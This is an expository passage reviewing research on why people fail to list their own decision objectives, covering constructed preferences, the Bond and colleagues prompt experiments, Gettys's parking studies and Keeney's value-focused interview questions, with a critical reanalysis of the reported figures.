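Schuman and Presser, who ran these experiments, found no strong support for the superiority of open questions but thought it would be a serious mistake to drop them, according to Effortmark's *Book review* of their later book. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested whether open answers reflect people's important concerns and found that, on balance, they do. This fits Study 1, where students were much more likely to have written their top-ranked objective than the others.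 Geer's finding does not show that open answers include all of a person's important concerns.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain why experiments of this kind seldom settle the matter. Researchers can in principle check answers about facts, such as a person's hourly pay, against outside records, but no such records exist for opinions or preferences. For these, researchers can give two versions of a question to similar groups and see whether the answers differ, though a difference does not tell them which version is better.

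Lists can create errors even when the question is factual. Media researchers often show people a list of newspapers or television programs and ask which ones they looked at in a given period. Kalton and Schuman report that such lists increase how much activity people report, but that part of the increase may come from people mistakenly counting earlier events as within the period. People shown a list of objectives probably also select some they did not already hold, and nobody can look up which ones those are.

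### Constructed preferences

It is harder to tell whether people retrieve an objective from memory or construct it when they see the list, and many psychologists doubt that there is always an objective to retrieve. Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of research on this question in *The Construction of Preference*. He argues that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions put their preferences together on the spot, and that these preferences "are not simply read off some 'master list'".

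Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank two options one way when they choose and the other way when they set prices. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets:

- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

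Each bet is worth nine chips on average. When the gamblers had to choose, they split about evenly. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice gives more weight to the odds. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but it mostly persisted. A few later experiments eliminated it in markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent.

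If neither answer is more genuine than the other, it makes little sense to ask which is the gambler's real preference. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) conclude that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, because the interviewer helps to build a set of values rather than uncovering an existing one. They therefore propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in that process.

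This literature seriously challenges the view that people simply forget their objectives, but most of Slovic's evidence is about how people weigh objectives. The gamblers all wanted to win money and to have good odds of winning, but how much each mattered to them changed with the question. An experiment like this can show that people construct their weights without showing that they construct the objectives. The importance ratings in Study 3 are more open to the challenge, because a rating is closer to a weight. The difference in importance between recognized and self-generated objectives might well have been larger or smaller if students had chosen between internships instead of typing numbers from 1 to 9.

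The idea more relevant to objectives themselves comes from Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), who hold in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ana may have cared about her family for twenty years without ever having formed the objective of spending this summer near them. If she recognizes that objective on a list, it seems wrong to say either that she had forgotten it or that the list gave her a value she lacked.

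Weber and Johnson take this middle position in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. They cite work from the early 1990s on situations where preferences might not exist beforehand, including Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" In their account, people answer a question about what they want by searching their memories for relevant experiences and attitudes. The answer depends on what is easy to recall at that moment, so it isn't completely stable, but it isn't built from nothing each time either.

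Weber and Johnson also argue that asking about a preference can change it. In research they describe, people who were asked once whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one in the following months. The students' high ratings in Study 3, five days after they saw the master list, therefore don't establish that the recognized objectives were long-standing concerns. An objective that a student first formed while reading the list could easily last five days, particularly if the student was interviewing for internships that week.

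### What would separate retrieval from construction

The most direct evidence would come from choices that people made before they saw a list. The students in Study 1 had already picked a business school, so the researchers could have asked where else they had applied. Some students recognized "geographic location" on the list but had not written it themselves. If they had applied almost entirely within one region, location had probably mattered to them all along. If they had applied across the country, construction or agreement would be more likely. This test would work only for objectives that people could have acted on before seeing the list, and a student might have applied within one region for another reason, such as cost.

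Researchers could also ask people to list their objectives twice, a few weeks apart, and show them a master list only after the second attempt. Any objective that appeared only on the second list would have come to mind without anyone naming it. If the person then checked it on the master list, the checkmark would be hard to dismiss as mere agreement. To tell whether the objective was old or new, the researchers would need to ask what had happened between the two attempts, since a conversation or an interview might have given the person a new reason to care about it.

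A third approach is to vary the master list. Half of the participants might see "is near family or friends" and the other half "does not take me away from family or friends", each in a random position among the other items. If people already held the objective, the wording and position should make little difference to how many check it. Large differences would suggest that people either formed the objective while reading the list or agreed with the item because it sounded sensible. Adding pairs of conflicting items, such as "gives me close supervision" and "leaves me to work on my own", would help to distinguish these explanations, because people who are working out what they want should seldom check both, while people who agree with whatever sounds sensible often will.

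## Why relevant objectives do not come to mind

Bond and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people miss objectives because they think too narrowly or too shallowly. People who think too narrowly overlook whole kinds of objective. For example, a student might list six objectives about salary and career but none about daily life. People who think too shallowly find only a few objectives of each kind they consider, as when a student lists one objective each about career, daily life and cost, and then stops. Many people probably do some of both.

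The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. Showing people categories of objectives should help those who think narrowly, while those who think shallowly may only need a reason to keep thinking. But there is better evidence for shallow thinking than for narrow thinking.

### What students said about their own omissions

Bond and colleagues first asked the students in the poster-buying survey mentioned in the previous section why they had missed some objectives. Of the 94 students, 78 gave a usable explanation.

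The researchers classed 49% of the students' answers as narrow thinking, such as "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". They classed 36% as shallow thinking, such as "lack of thought". Another 6% of students said that they couldn't put their objectives into words, 5% said that listing objectives was unnecessary, and 4% gave answers that showed they had misunderstood the task.

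These percentages correspond to about 38 narrow answers and 28 shallow ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sorting the answers also took some judgment, and Bond and colleagues, who did it themselves, don't report whether an independent reader would have sorted them the same way. They count "didn't think about the obvious things" as narrow thinking, but it fits shallow thinking just as well.

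More fundamentally, nobody can observe an objective failing to come to mind, so a student who compares the two lists afterwards has to infer what went wrong, much as a stranger would. The question was also leading, so students may have looked for a reason whether or not they had one. People may reasonably spend little time thinking about a minor purchase like a poster, so shallow thinking could be more common here than in choosing a business school. Bond and colleagues describe introspection as a way to develop hypotheses, and these answers can support little more than that.

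### Sorting the objectives into categories

To test this more systematically, Bond and colleagues went back to their three 2008 studies and divided each master list into four categories. The categories for internships were tangible benefits and psychological benefits during the internship, professional skills, and job offers after graduation.

They then compared each student's answers with a "random generation" model, which assumes that category makes no difference to what people remember. Under this model, a student who wrote down 43% of their relevant objectives overall should have written down 43% of those in each category:

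expected number in a category = objectives checked in that category × S / (S + R)

S is the number of self-generated objectives and R is the number of recognized ones. Suppose a student checked 14 objectives (R = 14), had written 6 of them (S = 6), and 5 of the 14 belong to one category. The model predicts 5 × 6/14, or about 2.1, self-generated objectives in that category.

Bond and colleagues ranked each student's four categories by how many self-generated objectives they contained. In Study 1, on choosing an MBA program, the top-ranked category contained an average of 2.60 objectives, compared with the model's prediction of 1.84. The bottom-ranked category contained 0.58, compared with a prediction of 1.36. (The paper's chart mislabels these results "Dissertation".) The other two studies showed the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that the students had thought too narrowly.

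However, ranking the categories this way creates a gap even when category makes no difference. A student's fullest category will usually contain more self-generated objectives than the model predicts, because the researchers selected it for having the most. Similarly, if four people each toss a coin ten times, the one with the most heads will usually have more than five.

The size of this effect can be calculated for a hypothetical student close to the Study 1 averages. This student checks 14 objectives and has written 6 of them, and chance alone determines which 6. The table shows the average result for two ways of dividing the 14 objectives among four categories.

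| | Fullest category, actual | Fullest category, model | Emptiest category, actual | Emptiest category, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, from Bond and colleagues | 2.60 | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Chance alone, categories of 4, 4, 3 and 3 | 2.48 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.45 |
| Chance alone, categories of 5, 4, 3 and 2 | 2.64 | 1.81 | 0.48 | 1.24 |

Chance alone produces gaps about as large as the ones in Study 1. Real students varied in how many objectives they checked and wrote, so this calculation does not prove that they spread their attention evenly. But it does suggest that narrow thinking explains very little of the gaps. A fair test would be to randomly reassign which of each student's checked objectives count as self-generated, rank the categories again, and see whether the real gaps are larger than the reshuffled ones.

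This problem does not undermine the case for shallow thinking. Even in their fullest category, where the ranking makes their lists look most complete, students wrote fewer objectives than they checked. In Study 1, they wrote 2.6 objectives in that category and checked roughly four. The omissions were therefore not confined to neglected categories, but this doesn't explain why they occurred. Students who forgot half of their objectives for any reason would probably fall short in every category.

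Whether an omission counts as narrow or shallow also depends on how researchers define the categories. Ana, the invented student from earlier sections, wrote objectives about pay, skills, coworkers and her career, at least one in each of the four internship categories, so her omissions are all shallow. If the researchers had added a fifth category for family and free time, she would have had no objectives in it, and the same list would look narrow.

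Other data from the earlier sections are mixed on whether people think too narrowly. In the Swiss wastewater survey by Haag and colleagues, participants brainstormed an average of 3.3 objectives across 2.9 categories, so their lists were short but not narrow. The Seagate Software executives provide stronger evidence of narrow thinking. They named about 36% of the specific objectives on the pooled list and missed a whole category in 34 of the 96 combinations of executive and category. If they had named the same share at random from eight equal categories, they would have missed a whole category in about 11. Uneven categories, a few executives who said little, or executives who did not care about a category could account for part of the difference.

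### How memory could produce these gaps

Bond and colleagues based their account partly on experiments in which people recalled lists of words. One starting point was category clustering, which the psychologist W. A. Bousfield demonstrated in 1953. People who see items in random order tend to recall them in groups of similar things, even when the groups are not obvious to an onlooker. Recalling one item makes related ones easier to recall, but moving to a different group takes effort.

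If people store or search for objectives in groups, they may exhaust one group and never reach the next. Bond and colleagues give the example of managers planning a factory, who might think of short-run concerns such as construction time, cost and regulatory hurdles, but not of whether the site leaves room to expand. Bond and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people often focus on either the near future or the distant future and neglect the other.

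A related principle, cue-dependent retrieval, is that people recall something more easily when they encounter something connected with it. In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone showed that people recall more words from a list when given the names of the words' categories. The extra words must have been in memory already. This could explain how Ana overlooked the objective she rates highest, even though Study 1 showed that important objectives come to mind more often. Nothing about pay or new skills would remind her of her family.

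Another of Tulving's 1966 experiments is relevant to shallow thinking. Two groups learned a list of 36 words. One group read the list, recalled as many words as they could, and repeated both steps until they knew all of them. The other group did the same, but tried to recall the words three times after each reading, getting stuck each time. Both groups learned the list in about the same time. Bond and colleagues take this to mean that many words people could not recall at first were still in memory and came back on a later attempt. Someone who runs out of objectives may therefore be able to recall more by trying again.

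Cues can also make recall worse. In part-list cueing, seeing some of the items on a list makes it harder to recall the others. Psychologists have struggled to explain this effect, which Raymond Nickerson called "a persisting enigma" in the title of a 1984 review. It seems to conflict with cue-dependent retrieval, since the items shown are related to the missing ones and ought to help. Memory research therefore doesn't settle whether to show people sample objectives. An example shows people what sort of answer to give, but it may also keep their attention on that sort of answer. A category name is less likely to do this because it doesn't single out one objective. Bond and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt in an experiment described in the next section.

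The analogy between words and objectives is limited because researchers in a memory experiment know exactly which words people saw, so they can tell that a missing word is a failure of recall. Nobody can check this for a missing objective, and people may construct some objectives on the spot, as the previous section explained. A category name could still help people construct objectives by giving them a starting point, but the word experiments don't test this.

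### Similar gaps in lists of causes and actions

People also leave things out when they list what might have gone wrong or what they could do about it. The best-known demonstration uses a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, a chapter first published as an article in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied judgments about why a car won't start. Experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

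Other mechanics saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. They should have counted all the cases from those branches under "all other problems", but they added only about half that many. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

This resembles the failure to list objectives, but mechanics might also underestimate "all other problems" for reasons unrelated to memory. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) considers three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Only the first closely parallels leaving out an objective.

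Research on listing possible actions is closer to the task of listing objectives, because participants start with a blank page. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, describes experiments at the University of Oklahoma that Gettys and three colleagues also reported in a 1987 article. Students imagined that they were on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage and wrote down every solution they could think of, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, grouped similar ones, and had other people judge how good each solution was.

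The average student wrote 11.2 actions, of which only two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The pooled list had 25 that met the same standard. About two thirds of the students suggested a high-rise parking lot, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time. Only 7% suggested the highest-rated action, improving the trolley and bus system. The average student did poorly on both of Gettys's measures: breadth, which counted only distinct types of solution, and depth, which also counted variations on each type.

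Most students missed the best action for fixing the parking problem. Missing some of the others is less serious, because one person can't fairly be expected to match the combined ideas of a large group, and nobody needs 25 good solutions. Missing an action also matters less than missing an objective if the person has already thought of a better action. Students with exceptionally high scores on tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, did much better, and a few produced lists nearly as good as the group's combined list.

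Another experiment from the same laboratory avoids the problem of a pooled benchmark. Participants saw which classes a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers knew how likely each major was, so they could calculate the chance that a list contained the right one. That chance averaged 34% for people working alone. A perfect list would have reached 91% rather than 100%, because participants were told to leave out very unlikely majors.

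Low motivation doesn't seem to explain the parking results. In a follow-up, Gettys offered some students up to a dollar for each good action, and they did about as well as students who were paid nothing extra. Students who earned 50 cents for every action, good or bad, did somewhat better, but still far worse than the pooled list.

The students also had little idea how much they had missed. They typically estimated that there were about three more good solutions, but the pooled list contained more than 20 others. Gettys suggests that people use the same memory processes to produce ideas and to estimate how many are missing, so both fail together. If people misjudge their lists of objectives in the same way, they would stop early because they think they are almost done. That would fit the earlier finding that MBA students added far more objectives after reading that first lists are usually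 less than half complete.

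## Experiments with short written prompts

If people stop listing objectives because they think they are almost done, a short written prompt might get them to continue. In 2010 Bond and colleagues tested several prompts in three experiments, using the procedure of the 2008 studies but adding the prompts before the master list appeared. They used sample objectives and category cues, which are headings that direct thought to one kind of objective, to counter narrow thinking. They also told people that their lists were probably incomplete, and sometimes asked for a set number of additions, to counter shallow thinking.

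A prompt can succeed on one measure and fail on another. One measure is the number of objectives people write, which is easy to count but proves little, since someone can write the same concern twice in different words. The other is the number they recognize on the master list but did not write, and only a drop in that number means they are missing fewer objectives.

### A second attempt under headings

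The first experiment, mentioned earlier, involved twenty doctoral students in business administration who were choosing a dissertation topic. Fifteen of them had not yet narrowed their search to one topic. They wrote their objectives on a page of blank lines, then turned to a page with five headings: academic objectives while a student, personal objectives while a student, professional objectives after graduating, personal objectives after graduating, and other. The instructions were to consider each heading and add anything else that mattered to them.

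The students wrote an average of 7.25 objectives on the first page and 4.5 more under the headings. Only four of the twenty added nothing. Of the 21.9 master-list items they then checked on average, the first page covered 9.6 and the second another 2.9:

share covered by the first list = 9.6 / 21.9 = 44%

share covered by both lists = (9.6 + 2.9) / 21.9 = 57%

With one extra page, the omission rate fell from 56% to 43%, but the students still missed more than nine of the objectives they later checked.

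Each objective added on the second page also covered fewer new items on the master list, about 0.6 compared with about 1.3 for each objective on the first page. Some of the later objectives probably repeated a concern that the first page already covered, and others may have matched nothing on the master list. When the students rated their objectives about a week later, they still rated the added ones almost as highly as the original ones, with averages of 7.3 and 7.7 on the nine-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant, although it came fairly close with only 16 students to compare.

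The main weakness of this experiment is that it had no control group. Every student got the headings and a second attempt together, so either could have produced the additions. The students also took the questionnaire away and returned it when convenient, so some may have had longer to think. Bond and colleagues asked the students how complete they thought their combined lists were, but did not report the answers in the paper. These would have been useful because Gettys's parking experiments suggest that people badly underestimate how much they have missed.

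### Headings and examples on the first attempt

In the second experiment, 194 students at an MBA orientation imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and listed their objectives once, with no extra attempt. The researchers analyzed responses from the 158 who completed every stage correctly. One group got blank lines. Another got lines under five headings: professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs, and other. A third group got lines with the first four already filled in with examples from the 28-item master list: "school reputation," "core marketing quality," "school ranking," and "faculty reputation."

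| | No help | Category cues | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed | 9.2 | 12.7 | 12.2, including the four examples |
| Objectives listed, corrected for the examples | 9.2 | 12.7 | 10.45 |
| Recognized objectives | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

Students with category cues listed 3.5 more objectives than students with no help, yet both groups later recognized 7.9 objectives they had missed. Bond and colleagues conclude that the cues made the lists more specific but not more complete. For example, a student who would have written "keep the cost down" on a blank page might write "low tuition" under professional costs and "cheap rent" under personal costs. The list would be one objective longer, but the student would be no closer to thinking of alumni support. Haag and colleagues also found no substantial gain from category cues in the Swiss wastewater survey.

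The examples seem to have done harm, since students who saw them recognized 2.9 more objectives that they had missed than students who got no help. Part-list cueing, described in the previous section, would predict this. But the result depends on how the researchers counted the four printed examples, which they explain for only one of the two measures.

Students with no help listed an average of 9.2 objectives, including 2.24 of the four given to the examples group. The researchers assumed that the examples group would also have thought of 2.24 of the four without help, so they subtracted the other 1.76 from that group's average of 12.2. The corrected average of 10.44 is not significantly higher than 9.2.

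The paper mentions no correction for recognized objectives. Suppose a student in the examples group checks "school ranking" on the master list. The objective would count as self-generated if the student matched it to the line printed on the first page, but as recognized if the student left it unmatched, on the reasonable view that the line was the researchers'.

If students left all four examples unmatched, they lost credit for the 2.24, on average, that they would otherwise have written themselves, which would account for about three quarters of the 2.9-objective gap. If they matched all four, they got credit for up to 1.76 objectives they would not have thought of, and the true gap could be as large as 4.7.

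The other figures suggest that most students left the examples unmatched. Students checked an average of 18.0 items, and the three groups did not differ significantly. If each group averaged exactly 18, students in the examples group had 18.0 − 10.8 = 7.2 self-generated objectives and had written 8.2 lines of their own. Had the four examples been among the 7.2, those 8.2 lines would have covered only 3.2 other items on the master list. The group with no help wrote no more lines but covered about 7.9 items besides the examples. A drop from 7.9 to 3.2 is hard to believe, but if the examples were left unmatched, the drop was only to 7.2, which is unremarkable. The paper doesn't give separate totals, so this reasoning depends on the groups having checked equal numbers, but the case that examples do harm still looks weak.

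The case that examples help is also weak. All four examples were about the quality or standing of the school, so they pointed students towards a single kind of objective. Four examples from different areas of life, such as the cost of living, a partner's job, the teaching style and the alumni network, might have worked better, but the experiment did not test such a set.

### Six ways of asking for more

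In the largest experiment, which dealt with shallow thinking, 295 students in an MBA decision-making class listed their objectives for a summer internship as an online assignment. About half (154) were still choosing an internship, and the rest had recently chosen one. Having already made the choice evidently did not make people better at listing their objectives. The undecided students listed an average of 6.55 objectives at first and the others 6.22, and both groups later added just over three.

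Students first wrote lists that averaged 6.39 objectives, then received one of six prompts at random. The simplest read, "Please review your list of objectives to see if you have missed any," and invited them to add what was appropriate. The other five differed only in their final request. They all opened with the warning described earlier, that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at first and that the missing ones are just as important. They then told students that most people can find more without much extra effort, and asked them to "think a little more deeply."

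| Prompt | Request | Average added | Share who added any | Average among those who added any | Importance of additions compared with first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Add any missed objectives (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% | 2.75 | Higher (8.41 against 7.37) |
| Deeper review | Warning, then "any additional personal objectives" | 2.77 | 88% | 3.16 | No significant difference |
| Add three | Warning, then "at least three more" | 3.08 | 87% | 3.56 | No significant difference |
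| Add six | Warning, then "at least six more" | 3.90 | 94% | 4.15 | No significant difference |
| Add nine | Warning, then "at least nine more" | 4.87 | 87% | 5.62 | No significant difference |
| Categories | Warning, then any additional objectives under four headings | 3.56 | 81% | 4.37 | No significant difference |

The four headings in the last prompt were tangible benefits, intangible benefits, professional skills, and attractiveness to potential employers.

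Giving students a second chance to add to their lists of objectives achieved very little on its own. The percentages and test statistics in the paper imply that 40 students got this simple review and eight of them added something, although the text gives the number who did as six.

The warning made by far the largest difference, mainly by getting more students to try. The share who added any objectives rose from 20% to 88%, while the average number they added rose only from 2.75 to 3.16. The second comparison is rough because the eight students who tried without a warning may have been unusually keen.

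The reason people stop looking when they aren't warned is less clear. *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance* (2015) reports seven studies in which people who kept going at a creative task consistently produced more than they had expected. One of the studies traced this to how hard creative thinking feels. Someone who struggles to think of a seventh objective may therefore assume there is no eighth. A warning that most people can find more would correct that mistake.

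The warning has several parts, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It told students that their lists were probably missing half of their objectives, that the missing ones mattered, and that they could easily add them. It also indirectly showed them what their instructor expected. A student who might have added nothing after a polite invitation to review the list could hardly do so after reading that most people can do better. Someone making a decision at home has no assignment to hand in and may respond less to the warning.

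Setting a target for the number of objectives helped somewhat more than the warning alone. Bond and colleagues took the idea from research on motivation, which finds that people do best with specific goals that are difficult but attainable. Across the three groups with a target, students added about 0.3 more objectives for each extra one requested. The effect is statistically reliable but modest, with the size of the target explaining about 6% of the variation in how many objectives these students added. Students asked for three added hardly more than those asked for any number (3.08 against 2.77). Those asked for nine added 4.87, a little over half the target, so the benefit seems to come from setting a high target that people don't reach.

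Some students in this experiment also received category cues after the warning, and they added 0.79 more objectives than students who received the warning alone. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and Bond and colleagues call the benefit minimal for people who are already motivated. That conclusion is a little too firm, because with 43 students in one group and 65 in the other, the result is compatible with no benefit but also with a benefit of nearly two objectives per person.

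The simple review also complicates the explanation of the dissertation experiment. Bond and colleagues tentatively inferred that the doctoral students' additions came partly from their second chance, because category cues had done so little for the MBA applicants. But the internship students added only 0.55 objectives when given a second chance alone, while the doctoral students added 4.5 without any warning. The headings must have helped, unless the doctoral students, who had volunteered for help with their own dissertations, were much more diligent. A fresh page with five headings and empty lines under each may act as a kind of warning, since it suggests that there is more to write. If so, category cues may be useful at the second attempt for much the same reason as a target.

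Every internship student who got a target or category cues also got the warning, and no student read the warning before writing a first list. It is therefore unclear whether a high target would work alone, or whether people would write a better first list if they already knew that most lists are half complete.

### How good the additions were

Bond and colleagues argue that asking for nine more objectives did not lead students to pad their lists, because students rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives. They found no significant difference in ratings for any of the five prompts that contained the warning, which suggests that the average across all six prompts did not hide a decline at the higher targets.

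This evidence is weaker than it looks because students rated only the objectives they had checked on the master list, so an addition that matched nothing on the list received no rating. If a student struggling to reach nine objectives wrote "have a nice desk", that entry would have raised the count of added objectives without lowering their average importance. The ratings show that students added some important objectives, which is the more useful fact for a decision maker, but they don't show how many unimportant ones students also added.

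The 2010 paper gives an average rating of 7.23 for objectives that students added after a prompt, but Keeney's 2021 article gives the same figure for objectives that they selected from the master list. If the later version is correct, objectives that people fail to think of at all are as important as the ones they list, which would be a stronger result than the 0.6-point gap in the 2008 internship study. The 2010 version is safer to rely on because that paper is the original report and describes the comparison in detail.

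### How much of the gap the prompts closed

The table of six prompts shows how many objectives people added. Measuring how much of the gap each prompt closed would also require knowing how many of those objectives matched a checked item that the first list had not covered. The 2010 paper gives that figure for the dissertation students but not for the internship students. It says only that a master list still helped people identify many more relevant objectives after the successful prompts.

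Keeney reports that the internship students checked an average of 20.1 items on a master list, which had 32 items according to him and 29 according to the 2010 paper. He divides the 6.4 objectives on their first lists by 20.1 and concludes that they had listed only 32% of their objectives. But one broad objective on a first list can match several items on the master list, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The same method gives 33% for the dissertation students (7.25 / 21.9), while the share based on their own matches was 44%.

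On average, each original objective on the dissertation students' lists matched 1.3 items on the master list, and each addition matched 0.6 new items. If the internship students' objectives matched at the same rates, their first lists covered roughly 8.5 of the 20.1 items and missed 11.6. The table shows what three of the prompts would have recovered.

| Prompt | Objectives added | Estimated missing items recovered | Estimated share of the gap closed |
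|---|---|---|---|
| Simple review | 0.55 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Deeper review | 2.77 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Add nine | 4.87 | 3.1 | 27% |

These estimates use a ratio from 20 people who were making a different decision, so they could be far off. In the most favorable case, where every addition matched a new item, the request for nine would have closed about 42% of the gap. On either assumption, people given the best prompt in the experiment still missed more than half of the objectives they had left out the first time.

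### The recommended order for a person working alone

Bond and colleagues end with advice for individuals, which amounts to a sequence of steps:

1. Write a first list without any outside help.
2. Try to double the number of objectives on it.
3. Keep the list and add to it over time, as Benjamin Franklin advised.
4. Pick two or more categories, such as short-term and long-term or personal and professional, and look for objectives within each.
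5. Use other prompts, such as the pros and cons of particular alternatives.
6. Ask friends, colleagues or people facing the same decision what matters to them.
7. If a ready-made list exists, for example in *Consumer Reports* or an online comparison tool, read it last and add whatever applies.

The advice to double the list follows from the finding that people usually produce 30% to 50% of their objectives at first. Doubling is a sensible target, but few people should expect to reach it. Internship students who were asked for six more objectives, which would have roughly doubled the average list, added 3.9 on average, an increase of about 60%. The advantage of a target over categories is that it requires no knowledge of the decision. Someone has to choose the categories, and a person who has overlooked a whole side of a decision may well overlook the category for it too.

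Support for returning to the list is more mixed. Bond and colleagues cite research in which people guessed a number twice, and the average of their two guesses was more accurate than either one. The comparison is loose, because averaging cancels out errors, while a second list helps only if it contains something new. In their 2008 internship study, students still left out about half of their objectives after a week of reflection. Those students had no warning that their lists would be incomplete and no target, so returning to the list might work better when combined with both.

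Keeney recommended a shorter sequence in 2021. People first write down everything they care about, add a few more values when they feel they have run out, and return to the list after a break. They then answer questions designed to bring out further values, ask other people for suggestions, and check whether each value on the list suggests others. This sequence drops the category headings, but people still think on their own first, because hearing other people's ideas too early may anchor them and lead to serious omissions.

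No experiment has directly tested the advice to write one's own list first. In all these studies people saw the master list after writing their own, so we can't tell what they would have lost by seeing it first. The nearest evidence is the result for the four printed examples, and much of that may be an effect of counting. Still, writing one's own list first takes little effort and preserves any objective that the ready-made list lacks. For example, a student who cares about a short commute can write it down before reading 29 items that don't mention it.

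## Interviews that start from values

An interviewer can respond to what a person has just said, whereas a written prompt gives everyone the same instruction regardless of what they have already listed. Keeney designed his questions about objectives mainly for interviews.

### Nine ways to ask

Keeney described these questions in 1992 and had a set of nine devices by 2007. The sample questions below adapt them to Ana, the invented student choosing an internship.

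1. A wish list. The interviewer asks for everything the person hopes to get from the decision, leaving practical limits aside: "If you could have any summer you liked, what would you want from it?"
2. Good and bad alternatives. The person describes an option, real or imaginary, and explains what makes it attractive or awful: "What is the worst internship you can imagine, and why would you hate it?"
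3. Problems and shortcomings. Dissatisfaction with how things are now usually points to an objective: "What was wrong with your last summer job?"
4. Consequences. The person thinks about what might happen after the choice: "What could happen by August that would make you regret taking the job?"
5. Goals and constraints. A target or limit usually stands for something the person wants: "You won't consider anything under $25 an hour. What do you need the money for?"
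6. Other perspectives. The person looks at the decision as someone else would: "What would your parents want you to think about?"
7. Strategic values. The interviewer asks about the person's long-term aims and what this decision could do for them: "What do you want from your career as a whole?"
8. Generic values. The interviewer goes through standard categories, much like the category cues in the previous section: "Is there anything you want for your health, your finances or your family?"
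9. Links between objectives. The interviewer takes an objective already on the list and asks how it relates to others: "Why does a stronger resume matter to you?"

The wish list comes first and is much like the task in the 2008 studies, where people listed objectives without prompts. In a column for oil and gas engineers, also titled *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney warns that people often think they have finished the list in under fifteen minutes and are always wrong. He tells them to double its length before trying the other devices.

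Questions about alternatives, problems and consequences give people something concrete to react to. Ana might know at once that she would hate spending the summer 2,000 miles from home, even if she had never thought of "be near my family" as an objective. Imaginary options are especially useful when the real ones share a defect, such as being far from home.

Most of these questions also don't name an objective, so Ana can't simply agree with one, as she could on a master list. Generic values are the main exception, because a heading such as "family" suggests an answer. Bond and colleagues tested generic values most directly, with disappointing results for people writing a first list. The experiments in the previous section did not test questions about imaginary options, problems, consequences or other perspectives, so it's unclear which of these are worth the time in a one-hour interview.

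Keeney later added questions about feelings and regret, according to the Alliance for Decision Education's *Your Decisions, Llama-Powered Cement Mixers, and the Lever to Ultimate Freedom*. People can ask themselves all of these questions, but Keeney finds that tedious and thinks an experienced interviewer gets better results.

Software can also ask some of the questions. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the Entscheidungsnavi, an online tool based partly on Keeney's approach, which makes users reflect on their values and name their objectives as part of a five-step process. A program can make sure nobody skips a question, but a good interviewer can also notice a vague answer or a hesitation.

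### How "Why is this important?" leads to ends

The question "Why is this important?" sorts means from fundamental objectives and can also bring out objectives that nobody has mentioned. Keeney's column has an example about an oil pipeline. Suppose an engineer's list contains only "follow authorized safety procedures", and an interviewer keeps asking why.

| Objective | Why it is important | Kind |
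|---|---|---|
| Follow authorized safety procedures | It helps to ensure quality construction | Means |
| Ensure quality construction | It makes accidents less likely once the pipeline is running | Means |
| Minimize operations accidents | Accidents can kill people, damage the environment and stop the flow of oil | Means |
| Maximize uptime | It lowers repair costs and increases revenue | Means |
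| Minimize loss of life | It matters for its own sake | Fundamental |
| Avoid environmental damage | It matters for its own sake | Fundamental |
| Minimize repair costs and maximize revenue | The company treats money as an end in this decision | Fundamental |

The engineer started with one rule about procedures and ended up with objectives about lives, the environment and money. Accidents are bad for several reasons, so an interviewer who accepted the first answer to "why" would have missed some of these objectives. The company should compare possible pipelines on the fundamental objectives only, to avoid double counting.

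Interviewers can't always tell when to stop asking "why". *Academic coaching and decision analysis*, which recommends the same question to people considering an academic career, uses a higher salary as an example of a means objective and buying a house as an example of a fundamental one. But someone might want a house to get a shorter commute, a garden or a sense of security. If so, a career that offered those things without a house could suit them just as well, and the interviewer should have asked "why" once more. If the person wants to own a house for its own sake, that is a fundamental objective and the interviewer can stop.

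Sometimes the answer to "why" is a broader version of the same objective. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of reducing the number of children killed in car accidents, which matters because it is part of reducing the number of people killed, not a means to it. Keeney therefore draws two diagrams. A hierarchy shows which objectives are parts of broader ones, and a network shows which objectives help to achieve others.

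*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) quotes questions from the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly for moving in each direction through these diagrams. In the network, "Why is that important?" leads towards ends and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads towards means. In the hierarchy, "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads to broader objectives and "What do you mean by that?" leads to more specific ones. If Ana says she wants a good location, asking "What do you mean by that?" could be enough to get her to mention her family.

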